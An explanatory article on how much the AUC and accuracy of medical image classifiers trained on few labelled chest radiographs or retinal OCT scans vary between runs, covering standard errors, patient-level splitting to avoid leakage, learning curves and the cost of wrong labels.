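# Training medical image classifiers from very few labelled images: variation between runs, reported AUC and reliability

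## How a classifier is trained, scored and repeated when labelled images are few

A medical image classifier is a computer program that scores how likely an image, such as a chest radiograph, is to show a disease. Developers usually build one by training a neural network on images that physicians have already labelled. They then measure how well its scores separate diseased from healthy patients whose images it was not trained on. The outcome is fairly predictable with tens of thousands of labelled images, but with a few dozen, two teams can follow the same procedure and end up with a good classifier and a poor one because they picked different training images, their computers drew different random numbers, or they tested on different patients.

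Readers of a published result often can't tell how much it varies between runs. A single reported AUC of 0.90, for example, may be what the method usually achieves or may come from a lucky run. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Variability is often unreported in related work too. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation (the outlining of organs or lesions) from the 2023 MICCAI conference on medical image computing. More than half gave no measure of variability, and only one gave a confidence interval.

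Labelled medical images are scarce because some diseases are rare, privacy rules make it hard for hospitals to pool their archives, and only expert physicians can supply good labels (Piffer, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2024). Labelling can take longer than developing the algorithm. Their review, *Tackling the small data problem in medical image classification with artificial intelligence*, covered 77 studies that described their own data as small. The datasets ranged from 16 to 299,000 samples, so authors evidently use "small" loosely. Only four studies explicitly reported an external test, which uses patients from a different source than the training images.

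Expert labels are also often inconsistent. *Learning to Automatically Diagnose Multiple Diseases in Pediatric Chest* cites an average agreement of only 33% between different readers of children's chest radiographs, and 55% between two readings by the same person. A wrong label matters more in a small training set, because it makes up 5% of the labels in a set of 20 but only 0.02% in a set of 5,000.

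### Images, networks and two ways of training

A chest radiograph is a single flat X-ray image of the lungs, heart and ribs. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to image cross-sections of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, 2018) describes OCT as the definitive imaging method for more than 50 common diagnoses. *Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) Images* (Kermany, Zhang and Goldbaum, 2018) puts the number of OCT scans at roughly 30 million a year. Each scan is a three-dimensional volume, but most classifiers process its flat slices one at a time. Neighbouring slices look almost alike, which causes problems later.

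The usual classifier for both kinds of image is a convolutional network. It slides small filters, each a grid of adjustable weights, across the image. At every position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so the output is large wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to those outputs, and a final layer combines everything into one score per class. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) used a very small network for OCT, with two convolutional layers of 8 and 32 filters, each five pixels square. The filters in its second layer have 6,400 weights, and the larger networks in common use have millions.

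To set those weights during training, the computer runs a batch of labelled images through the network, calculates a loss (a number that grows as the scores move further from the labels), adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. For *MedMNIST v2*, a set of small public benchmarks, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) trained their baseline networks for 100 passes through the data in batches of 128 images, and made the adjustments smaller after passes 50 and 75. On a set of 4,708 radiographs, that comes to about 3,700 updates. On a set of 20 images, every update would use the same 20 images. A network with far more weights than images can fit such a set perfectly by memorising it and then do badly on images from other patients, which is called overfitting.

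Developers can train a network from scratch, starting from random weights, or start from weights already learned on other images. Piffer and colleagues distinguish two ways of reusing learned weights, which are freezing them and continuing to adjust them on the new images, known as fine-tuning. The earlier images most often come from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million everyday photographs, and three quarters of the studies in the review transferred weights in some way. Filters that respond to edges and textures in photographs are also somewhat useful on radiographs, so the network has less to learn from the few medical images. Fine-tuning also removes some of the randomness between runs, because most of the weights start from the same values every time, whereas training from scratch starts each run from new random weights. The order of the images and any random cropping or flipping still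 differ between runs.

### The Kermany collection and its miniature copies

Much of the small-sample research on OCT scans and chest X-rays uses one public dataset, *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images*, which Kermany (2018) released to accompany an article in *Cell*.

The radiographs come from children aged one to five at the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Early Detection of Lung Diseases* (2025) reports that two physicians graded each image and a third checked the evaluation images. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) counts 5,856 images, 1,583 normal and 4,273 with pneumonia. Pneumonia makes up 74% of the official training set and 62.5% of the official test set, so a program that labelled every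 test image as pneumonia would be 62.5% accurate.

The OCT half is much larger. Shaw, in *AI, Transfer Learning, and Retinal Disease*, gives 108,312 training images from 4,686 patients, an average of 23 per patient, and 1,000 test images from 633 other patients. The four classes are choroidal neovascularisation (abnormal blood vessels growing under the retina), diabetic macular oedema (swelling from leaking vessels), drusen (fatty deposits that go with early macular degeneration) and normal. Shaw reports that the original network, which used transferred weights, classified 96.6% of the test images correctly.

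Yang and colleagues made two of their benchmarks, PneumoniaMNIST and OCTMNIST, from this collection. They cropped each picture to a central square and shrank it to 28 by 28 pixels, the format of MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits. The original radiographs measure up to 2,916 by 2,713 pixels. Smaller images take less computation, so experiments can be repeated many times, but Yang and colleagues warn that the small images may no longer show some diseases adequately and are not for clinical use. *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* (2025) lists newer versions at 64, 128 and 224 pixels.

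| Dataset | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs, official split | 5,232 | none | 624 |
| Chest radiographs, copy on the Kaggle website | 5,216 | 16 | 624 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 4,708 | 524 | 624 |
| Retinal OCT, version 3 | 108,312 | none | 1,000 |
| OCTMNIST | 97,477 | 10,832 | 1,000 |

A researcher studying small training sets typically takes one of these large sets, trains on only a few dozen images drawn from the training part, and scores the classifier on the full test set. The researcher can then put the images back and draw again to measure how much the results vary. Most hospitals with 40 labelled images have no such test set.

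### Why the split must follow patients

The table's three columns show the training, validation and test sets. The network learns its weights from the training set. Developers use the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training or which settings to keep. They use the test set to compute the final score, which is unbiased only if nothing in that set has influenced the weights or the choices.

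Two slices from the same eye share anatomy, scanner noise and often the disease itself. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a network can classify the second correctly by recognising its similarity to the first. Splitting the data by patient, rather than by image file, prevents this by keeping all of a person's images in the same set.

Tampu and colleagues compared splitting the data by image with splitting it by patient, training their small network from scratch 50 times for each method. On version 3 of the Kermany OCT images, the mean AUC was 0.950 when they split by image and 0.911 when they kept each patient's images together. On an older OCT set from 45 people, the gap was much larger, 0.985 against 0.817. The standard deviation across models and classes on that older set was 0.005 when they split by image and 0.055 when they split by patient, so splitting by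 image also made the method look about ten times steadier than it was.

An earlier release of the Kermany OCT images had this fault. Tampu and colleagues compared the patient numbers in the file names of version 2 and found that 92% of the test images belonged to patients who also appeared in the training set. Their network reached an AUC of 0.993 with that split, but 0.890 when they divided the same release by patient. Version 3 has no overlap, and Kermany now urges users on the dataset page to download the latest version. Readers need to check which version older results used before comparing them with newer ones.

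Studies of brain scans show a similar pattern. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment on magnetic resonance images (MRI) in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when the researchers split the data by person. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, on brain tumours, comes closer to showing the cause. Removing the leakage lowered the accuracy of the models with frozen weights by between 3.3 and 7.8 percentage points. The drop occurred on test images that had previously had a copy, or another image of the same patient, in the training data. For the 750 test images with no such link, the average change was 0.4 of a point, in no consistent direction.

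Even when a dataset is released with a clean split, later users can divide it carelessly. Yang and colleagues kept Kermany's official test images as their test sets, which protects the final score. They split the official training part nine to one into training and validation images, but they specify splitting by patient only for collections that came without an official split. If they divided the training part by image, nearly every OCTMNIST validation image comes from a patient who also has images in training, and validation scores will be too high. *Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays* (2026) went further and built a new test set of 523 images from the official training part. Its random split kept the share of pneumonia the same in the training, validation and test sets, which does not ensure that each child's images stay in the same set.

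### Counting pairs: the ROC curve and its area

Turning a classifier's score into a decision requires a threshold above which an image counts as diseased. The ROC curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of diseased cases above it (the sensitivity) against the share of healthy cases above it (the false-positive rate).

Suppose three diseased patients have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four healthy patients have scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. As the threshold falls from 1, it first passes the diseased patient at 0.9, and the ROC curve rises to one third. It then passes the healthy patient at 0.7, and the curve moves a quarter of the way to the right. The curve rises to the top as the threshold passes the other two diseased patients, then runs along the top to the right-hand edge as it passes the last three healthy ones. The area under the curve is a strip a quarter wide and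 a third high plus a block three quarters wide and of full height, which gives 0.083 + 0.75 = 0.83.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Three diseased and four healthy patients make 12 pairs. The patient at 0.9 outscores all four healthy ones, and the patients at 0.6 and 0.4 each outscore three, so 10 of the 12 pairs are correctly ordered, or 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists and its link to the Wilcoxon test, an older statistical test that makes the same count.

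AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A good AUC therefore does not show where to put the threshold or whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of disease. Unlike accuracy, AUC also does not depend on the proportion of diseased cases in the test set. For the four OCT classes, researchers commonly calculate an AUC for each class against the other three and average the results.

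With seven patients, reversing a single pair moves the AUC by 0.083. Larger test sets are less jumpy, and Hanley and McNeil worked out by how much. Write θ for the true AUC, m for the number of diseased test cases and n for the number of healthy ones. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured AUC and the true one, is then

SE = √( [θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (m × n) )

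with Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ).

Q₁ is the probability that two random diseased cases both score higher than one random healthy case, and Q₂ is the probability that one random diseased case scores higher than two random healthy ones. The simple formulas for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular shape for the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that other plausible shapes change the result very little.

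For an AUC of 0.90 with 50 diseased and 50 healthy cases, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The three terms in the numerator are 0.090, 0.401 and 2.089, which add up to 2.580. Dividing by 2,500 gives 0.00103, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.032. A 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.96. The two Q terms make up nearly all of the numerator because the 2,500 pairs come from only 100 people, so one oddly scored patient can put up to 50 pairs in the wrong order. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.006. Halving the standard error of 0.032 takes four times as many patients.

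Yang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.944 on PneumoniaMNIST for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, after training on all 4,708 images. The same formula gives a standard error of about 0.009 for this result, with 390 pneumonia and 234 normal test images. The 16 validation images in the Kaggle copy, eight of each class, would give a standard error of 0.083 at an AUC of 0.90, so a developer who used them to pick the best of several models would be picking largely by chance.

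These figures are somewhat optimistic when a patient supplies several test images, because the formula treats every image as a separate case. For example, the 1,000 OCT test images come from 633 people. Such formulas are also approximations that fail when there are too few cases. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested many ways of building confidence intervals on 24 imaging tasks and found that a reliable interval needs from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the performance measure and the task.

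### Three sources of variation

The Hanley–McNeil formula accounts only for the test patients and treats the classifier as given. *Training variability in the evaluation of automated classifiers* (2010) objected that, in computer-aided diagnosis generally, the error usually attached to an AUC reflects only the finite test set, although the training set is also a random sample and the AUC changes with it. Chen, Yousef and colleagues (2012) made the same point about classifiers that use gene measurements in *Uncertainty estimation with a finite dataset in the assessment of classification models*.

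Here, a run is one complete training of a network, from choosing the images to calculating the final score. When the network is trained on few images, three things can differ between runs.

- The training draw is the particular set of labelled images that the developer happened to have.
- The seed is the number that fixes the computer's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images.
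- The test patients are the sample on which the developer measured the AUC.

If the three act more or less separately, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add:

Var(AUC) ≈ σ²(draw) + σ²(seed) + σ²(test)

Because the squares of the standard deviations add, the largest one has a disproportionate effect on the total. If the three are 0.08, 0.03 (from the seed) and 0.04, the total is 0.094, and eliminating the effect of the seed would lower it only to 0.089.

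The sum is approximate because the parts interact. A network trained on an unlucky draw of images may also be more sensitive to its starting weights, and a particular test patient may be hard for one trained network and easy for another. *Assessment of multiple-biomarker classifiers* (Yousef, 2019), a paper on classifying patients from many biological measurements, shows that the full expression contains a cross term that shrinks with the product of the training and test sizes. This term is negligible with thousands of training and test cases, but may not be with 40 training images and 100 test patients.

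In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured each source of variation separately on five tasks, which ranged from sorting everyday photographs to predicting how protein fragments bind. For each source, they trained 200 times while holding everything else fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the images. A study that repeats its training with five seeds on one fixed set of images therefore reports real variation, but probably less than resampling the images would show.

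Their experiment cannot separate the variation due to training images from that due to test cases, because each resampling changed both. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the limited size of the test set alone could account for most of the variation due to data. This agrees with an old rule of thumb in pattern recognition that most of the uncertainty comes from the test sample. Yousef traces the rule to a derivation for a classifier already close to the best possible one, where small changes in the training data hardly matter. A network trained on 40 radiographs is far from that point. Beiden, Maloof and Wagner, in *A general model for finite-sample effects in training and testing*, found that when two classifiers are compared, the training sample is more often the main source of uncertainty. This makes sense because both classifiers are usually tested on the same patients, so an easy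 set raises both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. None of this work involved deep networks trained on a few dozen medical images, for which the share from each source can be measured only by repeated training.

Which of these variances the error bar should include depends on what the AUC is meant to describe. Yousef argues that it should describe the average over all training sets of the given size, so the error bar should include the training variance. He observes that developers call their algorithms frozen but keep adding data and retraining, after which performance can fall well outside an interval based on test patients alone. A hospital that installs one fixed set of weights needs the AUC of that network rather than the average over networks it might have had. André and colleagues consider both questions important but separate, because a confidence interval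 from a test set describes one existing model, while variation over training sets and seeds describes the procedure that produced it.

### Ten runs, three ways to report them

In an invented example, a team trains the same network ten times. Each run uses a new seed and a new draw of 20 diseased and 20 healthy images, but the team tests every run on the same 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients. The AUCs, from lowest to highest, are 0.62, 0.71, 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.93.

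If the team reports only its best run, the 0.93 mainly reflects how many runs it tried, because the best score rises with the number of attempts even when the method stays the same. For runs that vary around 0.80 as much as these do, the best of three would average about 0.88 and the best of ten about 0.94. The team also used the test patients to choose that run, so the 0.93 no longer comes from an untouched test set.

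The mean of 0.80 is a fair summary of the recipe, but it doesn't show how much the ten networks varied. Three scored below 0.75, and one of those was only 0.12 better than guessing.

The standard deviation of the ten values, 0.092, measures the spread across runs, or how much one network may differ from another. Dividing it by the square root of ten gives the standard error of the mean, 0.029, which measures how precisely the ten runs estimate the average. Authors report either one after a plus-or-minus sign, so "0.80 ± 0.03" and "0.80 ± 0.09" can describe the same runs. Unless the paper specifies which one it uses, the reader cannot tell a steady method from an erratic one that was run many times.

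The 95% interval for the mean AUC is 0.80 ± 2.26 × 0.029, or 0.73 to 0.87, where 2.26 is the usual multiplier for ten observations. The interval for the next network the team trains is much wider, because it must include the full spread between runs as well as the uncertainty of the mean. It is 0.80 ± 2.26 × 0.092 × √1.1, or 0.58 to 1.02. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the upper end is a sign that the bell curve behind the formula fits badly near 1. A cruder estimate doesn't assume a bell curve. If the eleventh run is like the first ten, it is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking, so it has a 9 in 11 chance, or 82%, of falling between the lowest and highest of the first ten AUCs, 0.62 and 0.93.

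More runs would not narrow the interval for the next network by much. After 100 runs with the same mean and spread, it would still reach from about 0.62 to 0.98, although the interval for the mean would shrink to 0.78 to 0.82.

Even the precise average has an error that the spread of the ten runs cannot show, because all ten networks were tested on the same 100 patients. If those patients happen to be easy to classify, all ten AUCs will be too high. For an AUC of 0.80, the Hanley–McNeil formula puts this test-sampling error at about 0.045, which is larger than the 0.029 from the runs. The two errors combined come to roughly 0.053. Reducing the test-sampling error requires more test patients, because further training runs reduce only the error from the runs.

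A small spread between runs can also mean that nearly all of them failed. In an early experiment, described in *How much data is needed to train a medical image deep learning*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2015) trained a network to recognise which of six parts of the body a computed tomography (CT) slice showed. They used 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 training images per class and repeated the training ten times at each size. Average accuracy rose from 8% to 96%. The 8% is below the one in six that guessing would give because they counted an image as correct only if the network gave the right class a score above 95%. The spread between repetitions generally shrank as the training sets grew, but it was also fairly small with 5 or 10 images per class, because nearly all of those runs failed. It was largest at intermediate sizes, where some draws of images were enough to learn from and others were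 not.

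## Retinal OCT classifiers trained on fewer and fewer images

The body-part experiment by Cho and colleagues produced a learning curve, which plots a classifier's score against the number of training images. A hospital deciding how many scans to label would want such a curve for its own task. For retinal OCT, two groups have published learning curves with repeated runs at every training-set size. Rokem, Wu and Lee (2017), in *Assessment of the need for separate test set*, trained a network from scratch and needed about 20,000 images to get close to their best accuracy. Miladinović, Biscontin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating deep learning models for classifying OCT images with limited data*, fine-tuned five networks and passed 90% accuracy with 345 images. In both studies the results varied more as the training sets shrank, though the two groups repeated different parts of the procedure.

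### Eleven runs at each of six sizes

Rokem and colleagues trained their network to detect age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a disease of the central retina, in scans from the University of Washington. They took the labels from medical records instead of asking experts to grade the images. Patients labelled as having AMD had a specialist's diagnosis, at least one injection into an eye and vision worse than 20/30 in the better eye. Patients labelled as normal had no retinal diagnosis and saw better than 20/30 with both eyes. From each scan the researchers kept the 11 central slices, shrank them to 192 by 124 pixels and gave every slice the patient's label. They put 9,493 slices into a test set and split the data by patient throughout.

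The researchers drew random subsets of 4%, 8%, 16%, 32%, 64% and 100% of the remaining images, with 11 runs at each size. They used three quarters of each subset for training and one quarter for validation. The training part averaged 2,693 slices at 4% and 68,719 at 100%. The network was a modified VGG16, an older design with 16 layers of weights. Each run started from random weights and lasted 75,000 updates, with a validation check after every 250. The researchers kept the weights that scored best in validation and evaluated them on the test set.

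Mean test accuracy rose from about 73% with 4% of the data to about 86% with all of it, and the spread across runs shrank substantially. To estimate how much data is enough, Rokem and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. They set the ceiling to the mean accuracy with the full data and estimated the curve's position and steepness from all the runs. The curve reached 95% of the ceiling, about 82% accuracy, at 20.8% of the data.

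At 95% of the ceiling, the network is 82% accurate and makes 18 errors per 100 slices, about 30% more than the 14 it would make at the ceiling. The researchers fixed the ceiling in advance, so the curve can't show whether accuracy would keep rising with more data than they had. The curve is also unreliable for very small training sets. If it is logistic in the share of data used and passes through 73% accuracy at 4% of the data, it still gives about 70% accuracy with no training images, when a network could only guess.

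The 20.8% comes to about 19,000 slices for training and validation together. Rokem and colleagues round this to 20,000 slices, which they convert to about 1,800 scans, or 900 patients per group if each patient contributed one scan. Even the smallest training sets held slices from roughly 245 scans, so the curve does not cover training on a few dozen patients.

### One subset trained eleven times

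There are two possible explanations for why the spread between runs shrinks as the training set grows. Small random subsets differ more from one another than large ones do, and at 100% all 11 runs used the same images. Alternatively, training from random weights may give inconsistent results on any small set, whichever images it contains. To tell these apart, Rokem and colleagues trained 11 times on a single 4% subset. Those runs varied about as much as runs on 11 different subsets, and their average peak validation accuracy was about the same. The researchers concluded that the variation did not come from sampling different images, and suggested that networks trained on little data reach different solutions depending on their starting weights.

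If that held generally, a developer with few images could remove much of the luck by retraining on the same images and combining the results. But the experiment is too small to establish this, because a standard deviation calculated from 11 runs is a rough estimate. Even when two groups of 11 runs show exactly equal variances, the 95% interval for the ratio of the true variances runs from 0.27 to 3.7, assuming the results are normally distributed. At the upper end, runs on different subsets would have 3.7 times the variance of runs on one subset, and the choice of training images would account for 73% of the total variance. The result is therefore consistent with any share from zero to 73%.

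Using only one fixed subset adds to the uncertainty. Some subsets may produce similar networks whatever the seed, while others, perhaps those with several ambiguous scans, may produce a different network each time. Rokem and colleagues could not know which kind they had picked. The similar average is weak evidence, because a randomly picked subset will often be close to average even when subsets differ a good deal.

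Rokem and colleagues compared the two groups of runs by peak validation accuracy instead of test accuracy, a choice that could have either exaggerated or hidden differences between them. Each random 4% subset had its own validation images, about 770 slices from some 70 scans. By the usual formula for a proportion, differences between those validation sets should have added a standard deviation of 1.6 points if every slice counts separately, and 5.3 points if all the slices of a scan are right or wrong together. The fixed subset had less of this extra variation, or none. The two groups still looked alike, which either counts in favour of Rokem and colleagues' reading or shows how coarse the comparison was. However, the peak is the highest of up to 300 checks, and the highest of many fluctuating readings tends to vary less between runs than a single reading, so using it may have hidden real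 differences.

The researchers also don't say whether they split the fixed subset into training and validation images again for each run. If they did, any two runs shared only about three quarters of their training images, so the control included some of the effect it was meant to exclude.

Rokem and colleagues reached roughly the opposite conclusion from Bouthillier and colleagues, who found on other tasks that resampling the data mattered more than the starting weights. Both results could hold, because Bouthillier and colleagues' resampling also changed the test cases. Rokem and colleagues also trained all 138 million or so weights of a large network from random values, which probably makes the seed more influential than it would be in fine-tuning.

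### Crossing training draws with seeds

A better experiment would repeat the fixed-subset control on several draws of training images, train on each draw with several seeds, and test every network on the same patients. This invented example gives the AUCs for four draws with three seeds each.

| Training draw | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
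| B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Variation within a row comes from the seeds, because the images stay the same. Averaging the four squared standard deviations gives a variance of 0.00105, so σ(seed) is about 0.032. The row means vary too, with a variance of 0.0042, but a little of that is left over from the seeds, since each mean averages only three runs. With S seeds per draw, the correction is

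σ²(draw) ≈ Var(row means) − σ²(seed) / S

which gives 0.0042 − 0.00035 = 0.00385, so σ(draw) is about 0.062. The training draw accounts for 79% of the combined variance. A researcher who ran the control only on draw D would have found a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds, and one who happened to pick draw A would have found 0.04.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, showed on text classification that measuring one source of randomness with the others fixed at a single setting can overstate or understate its effect. They varied one source ten times while holding the others fixed, repeated this under many settings of the others, and averaged the standard deviations. In one experiment, the language model Flan-T5 classified film reviews as positive or negative using a few labelled examples in its prompt. At one setting, changing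 only the order of the examples gave a standard deviation of 3.0 points of F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. That was more than the 2.2 points from varying everything at once, but the average effect of order over 20 settings was only 0.9 points. For another model, Zephyr-7B, a single setting understated the effect of the choice of examples, giving a standard deviation of 0.4 points when the average was 0.7.

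Pecher and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller language models on 1,000 labelled texts, training 1,000 times for each source of randomness. Across seven datasets, the choice of which texts to label and the split into training, validation and test sets had the most influence. Starting weights and the order of the texts mattered mainly in the two-class tasks. This is the closest available evidence on fine-tuning with limited labels from a study that separates the sources of randomness, but it concerns text, and the training sets were far larger than a few dozen examples.

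A crossed experiment also has limits. In the table above, σ(seed) includes any tendency of a particular seed to suit a particular draw. Reusing the same starting weights for every draw would separate out that tendency, at least for the weights. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) reports that researchers often use the random seed as one combined factor for starting weights and data order. The data order cannot be reused in the same way, because the images differ between draws.

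The number of draws matters more than the number of seeds for measuring the effect of the images. Ten draws with five seeds each take 50 runs but provide only ten means, one per draw. Twenty-five draws with two seeds each take the same computing time and, if the two effects are of similar size, measure the effect of the draw more precisely. Rokem and colleagues used 22 runs for their comparison. Dividing those runs into 11 draws with two seeds each would have given a direct but rough estimate of both effects.

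### Down to 21 images with pretrained networks

Miladinović and colleagues trained networks to separate healthy retinas from those with any of eight abnormal signs, such as fluid, drusen or a hole in the macula, the central part of the retina. They used 6,240 scans from the University Eye Clinic of Trieste, half of them healthy, with 5,526 for training, 614 for validation and 100 for testing. They then repeatedly halved the training set until 21 images remained. At each of the nine sizes, they trained five networks (ResNet18, ResNet34, ResNet50, VGG16 and InceptionV3) five times each, starting from weights learned on ImageNet.

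With 690 or more training images, all five networks averaged above 95% accuracy, and the choice among them made little difference. InceptionV3 did best on the full set, with 99%. With 345 images, all five still averaged above 90%. At 43 and 21 images, no network averaged 90%, and results varied much more between runs. VGG16 lost the most accuracy and varied the most, while ResNet34 and ResNet50 declined less.

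The smallest training sets are closer to what a clinic with a few dozen labelled scans would have, but Miladinović and colleagues shrank only the training set. In every run they kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on the validation set, so even when they trained on 21 images, they used another 614 labelled images to decide when to stop. A clinic with only 21 labelled images would have to stop training at a fixed point or set aside some of the 21 for validation, and its results would probably be worse and more variable.

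Rokem and colleagues reduced the validation set along with the training set. They found no systematic gap between peak validation accuracy and test accuracy, although the difference varied more when the sets were small. But their smallest validation sets averaged about 770 slices, and picking the best of 300 validation checks would be much riskier with only a handful of images.

It is also unclear how much of the randomness the five runs covered. The researchers describe five runs "for each DL architecture and training subset", which suggests that they drew one subset per size and trained on it five times. If so, the spread at 21 images reflects the order of the images and the random weights of the new final layer, but not which 21 images were drawn. Rokem and colleagues drew a new subset for each of their 11 main runs at every size below 100%.

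Five runs also give a poor estimate of the spread between runs. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation may be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the calculated value. With 11 runs, the range is 0.7 to 1.8 times. Five runs are enough to show that training became unsteady at 43 and 21 images, but differences in steadiness between models such as ResNet34 and ResNet50 could easily be due to chance.

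### What 100 test images can show

In a test set of 100 images, each image accounts for one percentage point of accuracy. If a network's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, and the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 6 points. A measured accuracy of 90% is therefore consistent with a true accuracy from about 84% to 96%.

The spread over five runs does not include this uncertainty, because all the runs were tested on the same 100 images. A margin of plus or minus 2 points at 90% accuracy requires about 860 test images. The 614 validation images would have given a margin of 2.4 points, but the researchers had already used them to pick the networks.

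Because all the networks were tested on the same images, comparisons between training set sizes are more reliable than the individual scores. The general decline is therefore well supported, but small differences between neighbouring sizes are not. For example, suppose one network classifies 99 images correctly, and another classifies 95 of those same 99 correctly and no others. The networks then differ on four images, all in favour of the first. If they were equally good, all four would favour the same network by chance one time in eight.

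The claim that 345 images are enough for 90% accuracy is uncertain, because the margin of error is about 6 points. The networks averaged between roughly 90% and 95% at that size, so the true accuracy of some of them may well have been below 90%, and the size at which accuracy reaches 90% could be a neighbouring one. Rokem and colleagues measured accuracy much more precisely. Their 9,493 test slices came from about 860 scans, so the margin of error at 86% accuracy is between 0.7 and 2.3 points, depending on how strongly errors cluster within a scan.

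Bouthillier and colleagues found that the simple formula for the margin matched the variation they saw in three classification tasks. However, the margin for the Trieste test set is probably wider than the formula gives if some of the scans come from the same eye.

Tests of this size are still common for rare diseases. *Deep Learning for Diagnosis of Choroideremia and USH2A-Associated Rod–Cone Dystrophy*, a 2026 study of two inherited retinal diseases, compared three networks with two ophthalmologists on 80 OCT volumes. The ophthalmologists classified 70 and 69 volumes correctly, and the networks did better by 8 to 12 percentage points, or between six and ten volumes. The margin of error for the ophthalmologist who scored 70 out of 80 (87.5%) is about 7 points either way.

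### Which scans and which patients

Miladinović and colleagues excluded scans below a quality threshold, scans not centred on the fovea (the point of sharpest vision), and scans on which their two retinal specialists disagreed. They don't give the number excluded for each reason. An earlier paper from the same clinic, *OCT-based deep-learning models for the identification of retinal key signs* (Inferrera, Borsatti and colleagues, 2023), gives an idea of the total because it used the same scanner, dates and criteria. The researchers screened 21,500 scans from 11,245 patients and kept 10,770 scans, about half. Both papers include 3,120 healthy scans, so they probably share much of their data.

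Excluding unreadable scans is reasonable if a clinic would repeat them, but excluding scans that specialists disagreed on is harder to defend as preparation for clinical use, because those are the patients for whom a second opinion would be most useful. Two specialists agreed on each remaining test image from the picture alone, so 99% accuracy means that the network nearly always matches experts on cases they find clear. To score it on the disputed scans, researchers would need another way to establish the diagnosis, such as a third grader, another kind of imaging or the patient's later course. Keeping those scans out of training also gives the networks cleaner labels than a busy clinic is likely to have.

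Rokem and colleagues excluded no images for poor quality, but they did select patients. They limited the AMD group to patients with poor vision who had received injections, which leaves out most early disease, and they removed patients with other macular conditions. Both studies therefore make the task easier than it is in ordinary practice.

Neither Trieste paper mentions splitting by patient. Inferrera and colleagues describe randomly selecting 10% of the images for testing. The clinic's collection includes horizontal and vertical scans through the same fovea, and the scans screened averaged nearly two per patient, so splitting by image would often put one scan of an eye in training and another in testing. Tampu and colleagues warn that even keeping all slices of a volume in the same set may not be enough when a patient has several volumes from the same region. Any inflation of the test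 results here is probably smaller than in their experiments, because two crossing scans through a fovea look less alike than two neighbouring slices.

Such leakage would also distort the learning curve. Suppose each test image has one companion scan of the same eye among the other 6,239 images. With an image-level split, the companion would be in the full training set for about 89 of the 100 test images, in the 345-image set for five or six, and in the 21-image set for almost none. Leakage would therefore raise accuracy mainly at the larger training sizes, making additional images look more valuable than they are. It is less likely to have inflated the results at 345 images and below than the 99% result.

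For some public datasets, nobody can tell from the released data whether the same patients appear in both the training and test sets. *A two-stage deep learning framework with progressive feature fusion and attention mechanisms*, a 2026 paper, uses one such dataset, OCT-C8, which has 24,000 retinal images in eight classes. It comes already split by image and without patient identifiers.

### How many more images wrong labels cost

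Miladinović and colleagues also measured the effect of wrong training labels. They randomly introduced errors into 10%, 15% or 20% of the labels and retrained the networks on the five training set sizes from 345 to 5,526 images. Then they looked for the smallest set with errors that matched the accuracy achieved by training on 345 correctly labelled images. The table gives their results as multiples of 345.

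| Network | 10% wrong | 15% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| ResNet34 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| ResNet50 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| InceptionV3 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| VGG16 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 3.8 | 8.8 | 14.4 |

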